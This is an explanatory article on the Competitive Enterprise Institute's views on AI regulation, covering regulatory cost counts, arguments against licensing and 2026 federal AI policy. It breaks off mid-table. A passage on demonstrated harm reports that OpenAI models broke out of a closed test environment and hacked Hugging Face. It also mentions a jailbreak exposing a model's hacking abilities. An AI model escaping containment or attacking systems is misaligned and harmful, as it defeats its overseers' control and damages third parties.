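# The Competitive Enterprise Institute on AI regulation

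## The institute, its AI writers and how it counts regulation

The Competitive Enterprise Institute (CEI) is a non-profit policy organisation in Washington, D.C., that campaigns for limited government and free enterprise. Fred L. Smith Jr. founded it in 1984 and ran it until 2013. Kent Lassman is now its president. Most of CEI's work concerns federal regulation of older industries such as energy, finance and transport, and it already had a settled view of what regulators do when it began working on artificial intelligence (AI). It opposes new AI agencies, most AI-specific rules, and licensing, which would require developers to get government permission before building or releasing an AI model.

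Four people stand out among the writers on AI at the Competitive Enterprise Institute (CEI). Clyde Wayne Crews, the Fred L. Smith Fellow in Regulatory Studies, has tallied federal rules since the early 1990s. Jessica Melugin directs CEI's Center for Technology & Innovation, and Alex Reinauer is a research fellow who often writes with her on antitrust. James Broughel, an economist with a doctorate from George Mason University, wrote *Rules for Robots*, a paper on AI regulation. In January 2026 CEI listed him as a senior fellow who was also visiting the Hoover Institution.

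Wikipedia's *Competitive Enterprise Institute* puts CEI's 2024 revenue at $8.84 million. Outside records of its donors are mostly old. InfluenceWatch, a database of advocacy groups, lists $2.28 million from the Lynde and Harry Bradley Foundation through 2016, $71,789 from a Charles Koch Institute programme in 2018, and about $2 million over seven years from ExxonMobil, which announced in 2006 that it had stopped giving. None of these sums came from a technology company, and none is recent enough to show who pays for the AI work. Some board members have posts at grant-making bodies: Richard Tren is a program officer at the Searle Freedom Trust, and Roger Ream sits on the board of Donors Capital Fund. In *CEI comments on Regulatory Reform on Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 submission to the White House science office, CEI includes a disclaimer that the comments do not represent the views of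 any donor. CEI's funding matters less because most of its numbers don't rest on private data. Crews prints his inputs, and anyone can redo the sums.

### Pages, rules and guidance

The federal government publishes a detailed budget for its own spending but no comparable account of the spending it requires of others. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Ten Thousand Commandments 2026 is out now* (2026) gives that gap as the reason for *Ten Thousand Commandments*, the annual survey that Crews began in 1993. The latest edition, *Ten Thousand Commandments, 2026* (Crews, 2026), covers calendar year 2025, almost all of it under Donald Trump's second administration.

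Crews starts with the *Federal Register*, the government's daily journal. An agency that wants to bind the public normally publishes a draft rule there, takes public comments, and then publishes a final version with the force of law. This is called a notice-and-comment rule, and it is what most people mean by regulation. The 2025 *Register* ran to 60,917 pages, 43 percent fewer than the record 106,109 in 2024. It contained 2,441 final rules, the fewest since the count began in 1976. Joe Biden's administration issued 243 of them in its last weeks.

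Crews warns that page counts are a rough proxy, since a short rule can cost a great deal and a long one very little. A bigger problem is that the counts don't distinguish adding regulation from removing it. An agency generally has to issue a rule to repeal one, so a repeal adds to the count just as a new mandate does. Trump's first-term loosening of fuel-economy standards took 1,105 pages. Many of the 2,441 rules in 2025 were delays or withdrawals, as Crews points out, but the headline count doesn't separate them from the rest.

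Guidance is harder to count. It includes memos, policy statements, bulletins and similar documents that agencies use to steer conduct without notice and comment. It is not supposed to be binding, though a firm that needs an agency's goodwill may treat it as if it were. There is no central archive. Trump ordered agencies in 2019 to list their guidance online, Biden revoked the order, and Crews now works from what remains of those web pages. He found 70,410 documents in 2025, down from 108,000 the year before. Missing web pages may explain as much of that fall as withdrawn guidance does, and the count doesn't show how much each contributed.

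### Building the cost estimate

The total cost of regulation is the figure that gets quoted, and it was $2.155 trillion a year in the 2025 edition. The House Budget Committee's *Competitive Enterprise Institute* (2025) repeated that figure in April 2025, and CEI cited it again in its comment to the White House science office. In the 2026 edition, the total is $2.153 trillion.

The base is a set of mostly official estimates from the 1990s and early 2000s. The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which reviews agencies' rules, was then still trying to add up the cost of regulation as a whole. Crews has since added the costs that OMB reports for new major rules, roughly those with an annual effect of $100 million or more. By the 2022 edition he had reached $1.927 trillion. Three additions then produced the $2.155 trillion:

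- $77 billion a year for major rules that OMB covered in its reports for fiscal years 2020 to 2023
- $32.5 billion for the paperwork of independent agencies, at an assumed $35 an hour
- an inflation adjustment to the older estimates of economic regulation

Crews calls the inflation adjustment slight. If the other two items were included in full, the adjustment accounts for the remaining amount, about $118 billion, which is more than the two items combined.

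For 2026 he makes two changes. He raises the line for economic regulation (rules on such things as prices, market entry and what firms may produce) from $539 billion to $552 billion to keep up with inflation. He then takes off the savings that the Trump administration claims for its 2025 repeals. The administration put these at $211.8 billion in present value, meaning that it rolled all future savings into one sum today. Multiplying by its 7 percent discount rate turns that into $14.8 billion a year:

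$2.155 trillion + $0.013 trillion − $0.015 trillion = $2.153 trillion

Three decisions account for over 80 percent of the claimed savings. The largest, at $129 billion, ended a requirement that many American companies disclose who owns them. Another, which the administration valued at $25 billion, let airline passengers keep their shoes on at security.

| Category in the 2026 estimate | $ billion a year |
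|---|---|
| Economic regulation | 552 |
| Environment | 417 |
| Tax compliance | 316 |
| Health | 215 |
| Department of Labor | 138 |
| Federal Communications Commission and infrastructure | 130 |
| All other | 128 |
| Financial | 91 |
| Department of Transportation | 74 |
| Department of Homeland Security | 58 |
| Major rules not tabulated elsewhere | 20 |
| Department of Energy | 19 |
| Department of Agriculture | 6 |
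| International trade | 3.3 |
| Claimed savings from 2025 repeals | −15 |

The 2026 edition gives no separate cost for AI rules, and Crews lists federally steered AI partnerships among the interventions whose cost is not measured. CEI's comment to the White House science office cites $2.155 trillion in general regulatory costs, then claims that there are "undoubtedly many government impediments" to AI. Such impediments may well exist, but the total is not evidence of them, because it comes largely from pollution rules, tax forms and old economic regulation.

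### How far the total can be trusted

Crews concedes at the outset that the true total is impossible to calculate, because much of a rule's cost lies in what people would otherwise have done, which no outsider can observe. His endnotes for the total repeatedly lead back to his own working paper, *Tip of the Costberg*, in whose subtitle he declares all such estimates invalid and calls for compiling them anyway. He describes the $2.153 trillion as a placeholder meant to push Congress into enforcing the Regulatory Right-to-Know Act, which requires OMB to give the public an official total every year. He says OMB has not produced one for two decades. That complaint is fair whatever one thinks of his number.

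The total leaves out benefits. Biden's White House said new rules for water heaters would save consumers about $11 billion a year, but a total of this kind counts what the new heaters cost and not the savings on energy bills. Crews quotes the White House's claim as an example of officials denying that interventions cost anything. His broader reply is that agencies judge the benefits of their own rules, like students grading their own tests, and that they rarely do even that. Of the 330 major rules in OMB's reports for 2020 to 2023, only 50 had dollar estimates of both costs and benefits. Fewer than 1 percent of all final rules in those years had any cost estimate in the reports.

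This is a good reason to distrust an official claim that regulation's benefits exceed its costs. It gives less support to Crews's own position, because the costs he adds and the 2025 savings he subtracts come from the same agencies. He may be right that agencies understate costs and exaggerate benefits, but then he should list the benefits as "unknown". Leaving them out amounts to counting them as zero, at least for a reader who takes the total as a measure of harm.

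A second dispute is over whether old cost estimates still hold. OMB's last full estimate, from 2002, came to $954 billion in 2001 dollars, or over $1.73 trillion today. Critics object that many old rules no longer cost much, because firms have bought the equipment, redesigned the product or moved to a technology the rule never covered. Crews answers that regulation's distortions compound over time, so old rules cost more as the years pass, but he offers no measurement that would settle the question. He also prints the old figures because keeping the outdated official categories on display embarrasses the officials who have failed to replace them, but that reason has no bearing on whether the figures are still accurate.

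The largest line in the table has another problem, because it seems to include transfers as well as losses to the economy. A transfer moves money from one group to another without making the economy as a whole poorer, as when a price floor takes from buyers and gives to sellers. Crews derives the line from OMB's 2002 figure of $487 billion for economic regulation, which the historical table he reprints splits into $150 billion of lost efficiency and $337 billion of transfers. He scales the figure down to $399 billion in 2013 dollars before using it. The efficiency losses alone would be about $197 billion in those dollars, so roughly half of the line still looks like transfers. Crews is right that transfers also distort markets, a point he makes about a different set of rules, but an estimate of lost efficiency is already meant to include that distortion.

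Other estimates vary too widely to help much. Nicole and Mark Crain estimated $3.079 trillion in a 2023 study for the National Association of Manufacturers, relying partly on regressions that link national economic performance to regulatory policy. Crews cites their figure as a sign that his own is low, but does not add it to his total. He also cites Francesco Trebbi, Miao Ben Zhang and Michael Simkovic, who used wage data to estimate that American firms spent between $79 billion and $239 billion on compliance staff in 2014, or up to $289 billion with equipment. They measured something much narrower, so their estimate does not contradict the larger ones, but the gap shows how much of any multi-trillion-dollar total lies outside what firms pay to comply.

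The cost per household inherits all of this and adds an assumption. Crews divides the total by the number of households in federal spending surveys:

$2.153 trillion ÷ 135.76 million households = $15,859

This calculation assumes that households bear the entire cost, through higher prices, lower wages or poorer returns on savings. Crews says the true distribution cannot be calculated precisely. He then compares the result with ordinary household spending and finds that the "hidden tax" exceeds every item except housing. That comparison is misleading because, if firms pass their costs on in prices, much of the $15,859 is already included in what the household spends on food, cars and rent, and should not be listed as a separate expense.

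### The Unconstitutionality Index

Crews's best-known ratio needs no cost data at all. The Competitive Enterprise Institute presents it on its home page as a special project.

Unconstitutionality Index = final rules issued in a year ÷ laws enacted in that year

For 2025 the ratio is 2,441 rules to 133 laws, or about 18 to 1. The ten-year average is 22 to 1. The Constitution gives legislative power to Congress, and Crews reads a high ratio as a sign that unelected officials now do most of the lawmaking.

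The ratio of rules to laws also changes for reasons unrelated to whether the rules are constitutional. It hit 44 in 2023 mainly because Congress passed only 68 laws; agencies issued fewer rules that year than the year before. Crews notes that most rules in a given year carry out statutes from earlier years. Repeals also have odd effects on the index. Of the 68 laws that Trump signed in 2025, 22 were resolutions striking down Biden-era rules. Each lowered the index because it counted as a law, while an agency that repealed a rule itself raised the index because the repeal counted as a rule. The ratio does show that agencies produce far more binding text than Congress does, but whether any of that text is unconstitutional depends on what the underlying statutes allow, which the ratio does not measure.

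Crews has other evidence that Congress seldom checks agencies. Since 1996 Congress has had a fast procedure for voiding new rules, and it has voided 42 out of 107,650. (He gives this as 0.0004 percent, but it is 0.04 percent.) He argues that because nobody can establish what a rule costs, elected members should have to vote for any costly or controversial rule before it takes effect.

### What counting misses

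In the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Misalignment by design*, Crews concludes that counting rules "can never tell the whole story". He writes that regulation, broadly understood, cannot be said to have shrunk under Trump, because much of it has moved out of the *Federal Register*. The 2025 counts look like a success for CEI's cause, but they omit what he calls regulatory dark matter, meaning government intervention that shapes markets but does not appear as an ordinary regulation. It includes guidance, executive orders, presidential memoranda, subsidies with conditions attached, procurement terms and public-private partnerships. In the year of the record-low rule count, Trump signed 225 executive orders and the government took ownership stakes in companies including Intel. According to Crews, most federal AI policy comes through such channels.

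He is surely right that a condition on a federal contract can steer a company as firmly as a rule. But the argument makes his counts hard to interpret, because he can take a rise as growth in the regulatory state and a fall as a shift to less visible regulation, so neither could count against him. His claim about 2025 rests on the separate evidence of the stakes, the orders and the tariffs, which one could accept without the page counts.

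Crews's attempt to grade what the counts miss is the Capitol Control Quotient. He introduced it in March 2026 in an essay that appeared both on the opinion site Issues & Insights (2026) and as the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *The most powerful monopoly isn’t a corporation*. It grades eleven sectors of the economy, on a scale from Low to Extensive, for four kinds of federal control:

- **Spending dependence:** how far a sector's revenue and capital rest on federal money, guarantees or implied rescue.
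- **Operational regulatory intensity:** how deeply rules and guidance reach into daily business decisions.
- **Entry controls:** how far licences, charters, permits and allocations decide who may take part.
- **Pricing and output constraints:** how far government shapes prices, production, product design or required services.

Crews finds federal steering built into the structure of sectors including health care, energy, telecommunications and "strategic technology". He finds less of it in retail and some parts of software, "for now". He compares the quotient with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, the standard measure of market concentration in merger cases, and argues that antitrust officials worry about concentration among firms while ignoring the far greater concentration of power in Washington.

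Pairing Crews's quotient with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index makes the quotient look more rigorous than it is. The index is the sum of the squares of each firm's market share, so two economists with the same sales data will get the same answer. Crews describes his quotient as "illustrative and comparative, not econometric" and expects to revise his grades. His four headings are sensible questions to ask about any industry, including AI. But two people could grade the software sector differently under all four, and the essay sets no thresholds to determine who is right.

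## The case against licensing AI models and creating an AI agency

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, asked the Senate in May 2023 to regulate companies like his own. He proposed a new federal agency that would license AI models above some level of capability and could revoke the licences of developers that broke safety standards. Later that month Microsoft, OpenAI's main backer, also called for an agency and licences in a five-point blueprint. In September, Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, released a framework for a law under which an independent oversight body would run the licensing.

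Markus Anderljung, Joslyn Barnhart, Anton Korinek and colleagues had made the most developed argument for the idea that July, in *Frontier AI Regulation*. They gave three reasons why regulating frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time, after the fact might fail. A model's dangerous abilities can emerge without warning, sometimes after release. Developers cannot reliably stop people from misusing a model once it is in use. And abilities spread quickly, because others can steal, copy or reproduce the model. If these claims are right, a regulator who waits for evidence of harm may act too late to undo it. They therefore proposed safety standards, a duty to register and report on advanced models, and enforcement, which could include licences.

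### Broughel's four steps

Broughel, in *Rules for Robots* (2023), gave CEI's answer later that year. He accepts that AI will need some rules. His complaint is that the people proposing them have skipped the work that federal agencies should do before any expensive regulation. He takes the procedure mainly from an executive order that Bill Clinton signed in 1993 and a White House circular of 2003, and he wants Congress to follow it too:

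1. Demonstrate that a problem exists. This takes evidence of a market failure (roughly, a need that people would pay to have met and that the market leaves unmet), proof that it is severe or systemic, and a tested theory of its cause.
2. Define the desired outcome, along with the data and interim milestones that would show progress towards it.
3. List the alternatives. Doing nothing comes first, followed by such options as repealing old rules, industry self-regulation, voluntary standards and existing law.
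4. Rank the alternatives. An analyst can compare costs and benefits in dollars, compare the cost of each harm avoided, or set the risks that a rule reduces against the risks it creates.

For the first step, Broughel gives the example of a facial recognition system that misidentifies people of one race more often than others. If the cause is unrepresentative training data, a rule that makes the company correct each mistake leaves that cause in place. For the third, he lists nine ways to make driverless cars safer, from liability law to a database of accidents. Mandatory testing before release is one of the nine, so a regulator who compares several versions of it has considered only one option. Licensing AI is also only one option. Broughel counts registration and certification as milder alternatives, so an advocate of licensing has to explain why those would not be enough.

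Most of the 2023 proposals fail this test. Altman and the senators proposed an institution without saying what it would measure or how anyone would know whether it had worked. Broughel also faults the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause on AI research, because its signers assumed that more computing power means more risk. But the procedure suits problems that a government can study while they happen and correct afterwards. Anderljung and colleagues doubt that frontier models are such a problem, and asking for better evidence doesn't resolve their concern if the evidence appears only when the damage does.

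### Capture and barriers to entry

Broughel expects licences to protect the companies that already lead the market. He draws on the economist George Stigler, who argued in 1971 that industries often seek regulation because it keeps rivals out. A few firms stand to gain a lot, so they lobby hard, while each customer loses too little to fight back. The regulator ends up serving the firms it oversees instead of the public, which economists call regulatory capture. Broughel adds that old rules stay in place as new ones are added, and that large firms can best afford the lawyers to deal with them.

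His evidence comes from occupational licensing, the requirement to get government permission before working in a trade. Studies he cites find that it reduces competition, often with little or no gain in quality or safety, and that it can disadvantage foreigners and people of colour. He thinks AI licences would similarly harm small firms and open-source developers, who publish their models for others to use and modify. He suggests that some advocates of AI licensing may mainly want to stifle their open-source competitors.

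Altman's conduct in 2023 gave some reason for suspicion. Brookings' *The three challenges of AI regulation* reports that nine days after his Senate testimony, he warned that OpenAI would stop operating in Europe if it could not comply with the European Union's planned AI law. The warning could mean that OpenAI wanted regulation only if it helped write the rules, or that it sincerely wanted rules but thought the European ones were bad.

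The comparison with occupational licensing is the weak part of Broughel's argument. A hairdressing licence keeps out people who could otherwise start work with very little money, whereas a frontier AI licence would apply to a handful of companies that already need enormous sums to compete. Drug approval is a closer comparison, but Broughel gives it only two sentences. Altman's proposal also exempted developers below a threshold, and Broughel himself recommends lighter requirements for small firms. A high enough threshold would exempt most start-ups.

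The threshold doesn't help a developer who wants to publish a frontier model openly. Once a model is on other people's computers, its maker can't monitor its use or withdraw it, so a licence that required either would amount to a ban on open release. Broughel thinks that would be a loss, because open models reduce the power of the big technology companies. Anderljung and colleagues see unrestricted copying of dangerous abilities as one of the main reasons to regulate, and evidence on the licensing of barbers can't settle that disagreement.

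The leading developers also no longer want the same thing. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* compares proposals that OpenAI and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published in June 2026. Anthropic wants tests modelled on aviation safety, after which the government could block or reverse the release of a model that fails. Under OpenAI's plan, the evaluator could not block a release. OpenAI's chief executive asked for licensing in 2023, so if licensing benefits incumbents, it is odd that the company now proposes something weaker.

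Broughel does not rule out licensing, but he would treat any such scheme with "extreme skepticism" unless its advocates showed a clear path to success, gave flexibility to small firms and open-source developers, and made repeal easy. He suggests, for example, a sunset clause that would make the scheme hard to renew without strong evidence that it was working. Legislators could write all of this into a bill, but he says nobody had offered to as of 2023.

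He objects more strongly to new agencies. He argues that existing agencies already have authority over much of what AI does, and that even a commission set up to study AI regulation would look for reasons to justify its existence. He prefers to wait and see which risks emerge. He is also doubtful about an international body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency because of that agency's mixed record with Iran and North Korea.

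### Prevention, resilience and the eight scenarios

These objections reflect Broughel's broader rejection of the precautionary principle, which holds that it is better to be safe than sorry. He agrees with the legal scholar Cass Sunstein that the principle is incoherent, because blocking a technology has dangers too. His example is golden rice, which scientists engineered to prevent vitamin A deficiency. By some estimates, regulation delayed it by up to ten years, and many people in poor countries died as a result.

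Broughel makes an exception for harms that are fairly likely, devastating and irreversible. He considers it reasonable to legally limit access to AI software that would probably give people easy ways to produce dangerous pathogens. He writes that advocates of strict restrictions "stand on the firmest ground" in such cases. This is a large concession, since it covers much of what worried Anderljung and colleagues. The remaining dispute is over how likely such harms are and who has to prove it.

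For artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of tasks, Broughel adapts a framework that CEI's founder, Fred Smith, wrote in 1997 about climate policy. Smith distinguished two answers to risk. Prevention means stopping harm in advance through rules. Resilience means relying on markets and growing wealth, so that a richer society can absorb and adapt to whatever happens. Broughel asks whether AGI is possible, how bad the risk would be and whether policy could achieve the desired outcome. The answers give eight scenarios:

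| Is AGI feasible? | Size of the risk | Can policy achieve the desired outcome? | Broughel's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | – | – | Resilience |
| Yes | Existential | No | Resilience |
| Yes | Existential | At high cost | Either |
| Yes | Existential | At low cost | Either |
| Yes | Moderate | No | Resilience |
| Yes | Moderate | At high cost | Either |
| Yes | Moderate | At low cost | Either |
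| Yes | Benign | No policy needed | Resilience |

Resilience wins four cases, prevention wins none, and four are open. Broughel concludes that resilience should be the default.

That doesn't follow, because in the four cases that resilience wins, there is either nothing to prevent or no way to prevent it, so prevention loses by definition. The total also depends on how finely Broughel divides the rows. If he had added a "medium cost" row for existential risks and another for moderate ones, resilience would have won four cases out of ten, although nothing about AI would have changed. He leaves even the existential, low-cost case open because prevention can backfire. For example, a ban might hold back careful developers and leave the field to North Korea or criminal hackers. That is a serious worry about particular policies, but a policy that backfires has not achieved the desired outcome at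 low cost, so it belongs in a different row.

Counting the cases also leaves out how likely each one is and how much is at stake. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose there is a 95 percent chance of being in one of the four cases where resilience is the better strategy, and a 5 percent chance of a disaster that would do 1,000 units of damage even after a richer society had adapted as well as it could. A preventive rule would do 10 units of harm whatever happens, and would halve the damage from the disaster.

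Expected loss with resilience alone = 0.05 × 1,000 = 50

Expected loss with the rule = 10 + 0.05 × 500 = 35

The rule is the better choice, although it is a waste of money 95 percent of the time. Other assumptions reverse the result:

| Illustrative assumptions | Resilience alone | With the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 5% chance of disaster, rule halves the damage | 50 | 35 |
| 1% chance of disaster, rule halves the damage | 10 | 15 |
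| 5% chance of disaster, rule cuts the damage by a tenth | 50 | 55 |

Broughel distrusts this kind of sum when the stakes are existential. He borrows the term Pascal's mugging from the philosopher Nick Bostrom for the argument that any cost is worth bearing if it reduces even the remotest chance of human extinction. His distrust is reasonable, because if the disaster in the example cost a million units, a chance of one in 50,000 would be enough to justify the rule, and nobody can estimate chances that small. He would set the sum aside and ask for evidence that the problem exists and that the solution would work. That is sensible for remote risks, but a 5 percent risk is not remote. Refusing to do the sum then favours the opponents of regulation, because Broughel puts the burden of proof on its supporters. Yet he also argues, against the precautionary principle, that there is no safe option,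 and if that is true, waiting is risky too.

### The demand for demonstrated harm in 2026

When Broughel wrote, he could fairly say that concrete evidence of existential risk from AI was scarce. His colleague Melugin similarly argued in a Fox News opinion piece for identifying actual problems before constraining AI. She added that adversarial countries would not follow American restrictions. There is now some evidence of AI risk, at least for cyberattacks.

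The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, has evaluated the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. The Cato Institute (2026) cites that evaluation for documented instances of Mythos detecting and exploiting security flaws, and adds that Anthropic chose to share the model with select partners. Defenders can also use a model's ability to find flaws. According to Fortune's *Anthropic Fable and Mythos are restored* (2026), they were eager to find flaws with Mythos and patch them before attackers had anything as capable.

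A strict reader of Broughel's first step could reply that an ability to hack has no victims until someone uses it, but AI models have already hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share such models. According to the law firm Spencer Fane, OpenAI revealed in July 2026 that GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased OpenAI prototype had broken out of a closed test environment and into the platform. One break-in may not meet Broughel's requirement of a systemic problem. But his exception for pathogens requires only that harm be likely, and by that standard test results count as evidence before anyone gets hurt. The exception fits cyberattacks less well because a company can usually restore its systems, whereas a pandemic can't be undone. An attack on hospitals or a power grid would come much closer to fitting.

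None of this shows that a licence is the right response. The models attacked Hugging Face during testing, so a licence that OpenAI needed only for release would have come too late. A licence to train models or run them internally would have applied earlier, but it would have been far more intrusive. Sexton (2026) argues for mandatory vetting in *Check Before Launch*, pointing out that the United States already vets cars, medicines and nuclear technology. But he also reports that the federal centre responsible for testing AI models has a budget of $15 million, which is too small to assess them systematically. If a regulator without the capacity to assess models issued the licences, they would cause the delay Broughel fears and add little safety.

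Waiting has also become harder to defend. Broughel presumed that early signs would precede any catastrophe, and the findings on Mythos and the attack on Hugging Face, both public by late July 2026, look like such signs. Waiting for more would further delay any rule, because an agency already needs time to draft one, take comments and publish the final version.

### The executive order and the export controls

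The 2023 proposals did not become federal law. On June 2, 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, asking developers to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release (Cameron, 2026, *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*). Classified benchmarks determine which models the review covers (Coleman, 2026, *Coleman’s AI Policy Update (August 3–7, 2026)*). Participation is voluntary, and the order explicitly rejects any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

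CEI responded the same day in *Trump EO on AI recognizes innovation imperative but leaves room for overreach*. Crews praised the rejection of licensing but was uneasy about the government's growing role in identifying frontier models and choosing "trusted partners". He connected this role to the fusion of government power with private AI firms, which he calls misalignment by design, and warned against turning voluntary collaboration into "an unofficial system of AI governance". Melugin thought the order "wisely stops short" of mandatory licensing but leaves plenty of room for overreach. She wanted Congress to deliberate carefully on the balance between safety and innovation.

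Ten days later, at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), the department demanded that Anthropic cut off every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, from its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including its own foreign employees. The department relied on export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners. An online service can't easily check each user's citizenship, and Anthropic took both models offline for everyone.

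Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026) reported that Anthropic had 90 minutes to act. Amazon had told officials about a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards that could expose its hacking abilities. Amazon both sells competing AI models and is a large investor in Anthropic, so its motives are unclear. Even if Amazon acted in good faith, its private warning led officials to shut down another company's product, which should alarm anyone worried about regulatory capture.

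In late June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that it would no longer need a licence to give Mythos 5 to certain "trusted partners" on a list, according to *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic’s Mythos but Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026). The department lifted the controls on June 30 (Congressional Research Service, *Federal Government and Anthropic*). Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose them if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments, and Spencer Fane found no defined criteria for reimposing them.

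Critics who seldom agree described the outcome in similar terms. Fortune called it "essentially a licensing regime" that the government officially denied running. The progressive Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* made the same charge about the framework that followed in August. In the libertarian magazine Reason, *The White House vs. Anthropic's New AI Model* (2026) argued that the clause against licensing is worthless if officials can restrict any model that skipped their review. Adam Thierer, whose work Broughel cites throughout his paper, and Neil Chilson warned that arbitrary controls would make companies hold back new models, according to the R Street Institute's *Anthropic model takedown fuels warning of ‘ad hoc’ AI regulation*.

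Only part of this is literally licensing. For 18 days in June, the government required a licence for foreigners to use two models, although it imposed the requirement after their release. The review before release is different because developers may lawfully decline it. Few would do so lightly after seeing what happened to Anthropic, and the critics have this pressure in mind.

The details of the review remain secret. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that officials went through a draft framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others on August 4, and that the White House had no plans to publish it. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked Trump to release it. By mid-October he had not, and *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still could not establish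 which models it covered. A secret framework fails Broughel's test more completely than any of the 2023 proposals, because outsiders can't even check what outcome it is meant to achieve.

Searches turned up no CEI statement on the shutdown or the August framework, though one may exist. The warning in the June 2 statement has held up well. Crews had singled out trusted partners as a danger, and by the end of the month Lutnick was deciding which organisations could use Mythos 5. The statement's praise has held up less well, because the formal rejection of licensing gave Anthropic no protection.

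The episode also raises a problem for Broughel's advice to rely on existing authority before creating more. The Commerce Department relied on existing laws, which Congress wrote for other purposes, and gave a company 90 minutes to comply. A licensing statute could at least have required published criteria, a deadline for decisions and a right of appeal. CEI could fairly answer that such a statute would leave the export controls in place, so developers would face two gatekeepers instead of one. To avoid that, Congress would have to narrow the Commerce Department's power in the same law.

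## Crews on executive orders, agency guidance and government funding of AI

Crews argues that government's own funding, purchasing and use of AI is a larger threat than what private companies might do with it, and that much of this government activity does not appear in any count of regulations. He thinks the debate over AI regulation concentrates on the wrong danger, since most proposals are about how government should restrain companies.

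Crews gives his reasons in *Misalignment by design*, a two-part essay the Competitive Enterprise Institute published in September 2026. AI makes it far cheaper to collect information, monitor people, classify them and predict what they will do. Crews thinks these abilities can be liberating in voluntary dealings between private parties, but a government can compel people to deal with it. The cost of watching millions of people used to hold agencies back, and he expects officials to use the new capacity once they have it. He also thinks federal money changes what companies build. In *CEI Report*, a June 2026 press release from the institute, he warns that AI will serve political priorities when government is "partner, funder, regulator, and customer simultaneously".

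Crews's phrase "misalignment by design" plays on a technical term. Researchers call an AI system aligned if it pursues the goals its designers intend. Crews uses "misalignment" to mean the deliberate entanglement of government power with private AI firms. Solving one problem doesn't solve the other, because a perfectly aligned surveillance system would do exactly what the officials in charge wanted, and a company with no federal contracts could still lose control of its model.

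Some of Crews's evidence is weaker than his claim. *Welcome to the Machine* (Crews, 2026) cites a House Judiciary Committee report on federal pressure to censor AI, but the committee's Republican majority produced it. It also cites the Disinformation Governance Board, which the Department of Homeland Security set up in 2022 and abandoned within months. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is a better example. According to Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*, the company resisted the use of its models for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. In that case a private firm was trying to restrain the government, while most AI regulation assumes the reverse.

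### From the 2023 commitments to the 2026 Accord

In July 2023 Biden announced voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Their promises included testing models before release and developing ways to mark AI-generated content. Within days Crews objected in the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Careful*, calling the seven "select elite companies" and warning that federal "blueprints" would further cartelise the sector. The companies had not fixed prices or output, as a cartel does, but a firm that helps to define good practice can define it as whatever it already does, and smaller rivals were not included.

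Biden's executive order of October 2023 was much broader, with more than 150 requirements. Most were instructions to federal agencies, but one applied directly to companies. It used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, to make developers of the largest models report their training plans and safety tests to the government. The Commerce Department proposed a rule in September 2024 to make this reporting regular but never finalized it, so the requirement added nothing to Crews's count of final rules. Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

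In March 2024 an OMB memo on agencies' own use of AI required them to appoint chief AI officers, list their uses of AI and, by December, stop any use that affected people's rights or safety unless it met minimum safeguards. Crews used the memo to argue that the debate was neglecting federal funding and use of AI. Yet the memo covered federal use and did some of what he wants. The safeguards were also easy to avoid or remove, because agencies could waive them and a new administration could replace the memo, as Trump's did in April 2025.

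Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 had no legal force of its own, and he signed executive orders to carry out parts of it. One order created a programme to promote American AI abroad in packages that include hardware, data systems, models and applications, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025). Crews welcomed the plan's call to remove red tape. But in the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Trump's AI Action Plan*, he objected to building AI infrastructure on federal sites and to subsidising exports through the Export-Import Bank, a federal agency that finances foreign purchases of American goods. He called for a "national pause" on subsidies, centralised frameworks and federal deployment of AI.

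His colleagues also expressed both praise and alarm in the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *CEI experts react to White House AI Action Plan*. Melugin called the plan "a mixed bag". Paige Lambermont, a research fellow, liked the faster permits for data centres and their power supply, but wanted Congress to speed up permits for everyone. Ryan Young, CEI's senior economist, warned that export subsidies would reward companies for courting officials instead of improving their technology.

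Crews was less consistent about "woke AI". He praised Trump for purging federal procurement of ideological bias, but setting conditions on the output of models the government buys is a clear case of the steering he condemns elsewhere. A later president could use the same kind of condition to demand the opposite. Melugin asked who would separate bias from minority opinion, and Crews's own theory should have led him to ask the same question.

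The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and the leaders of six companies signed in September 2026, looks much like the 2023 commitments. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI signed both. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the companies promised internal controls, an independent external auditor and a board committee to review the auditor's findings. Trump called the Accord "morally binding", and its text leaves open the possibility of making the steps law later. Carter (2026) reported in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* that days later Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence.

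CEI does not appear to have commented on the Accord. In its June statement, it had already warned against turning voluntary collaboration into unofficial governance, and an AI task force under the head of the intelligence agencies is close to what Crews feared. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, makes the opposite complaint, that the companies remain free to define their own oversight. Both complaints could be right, because officials can gain informal influence over companies without obtaining any safeguard the public could enforce.

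| Document | Kind of instrument | Would a count of final rules register it? |
|---|---|---|
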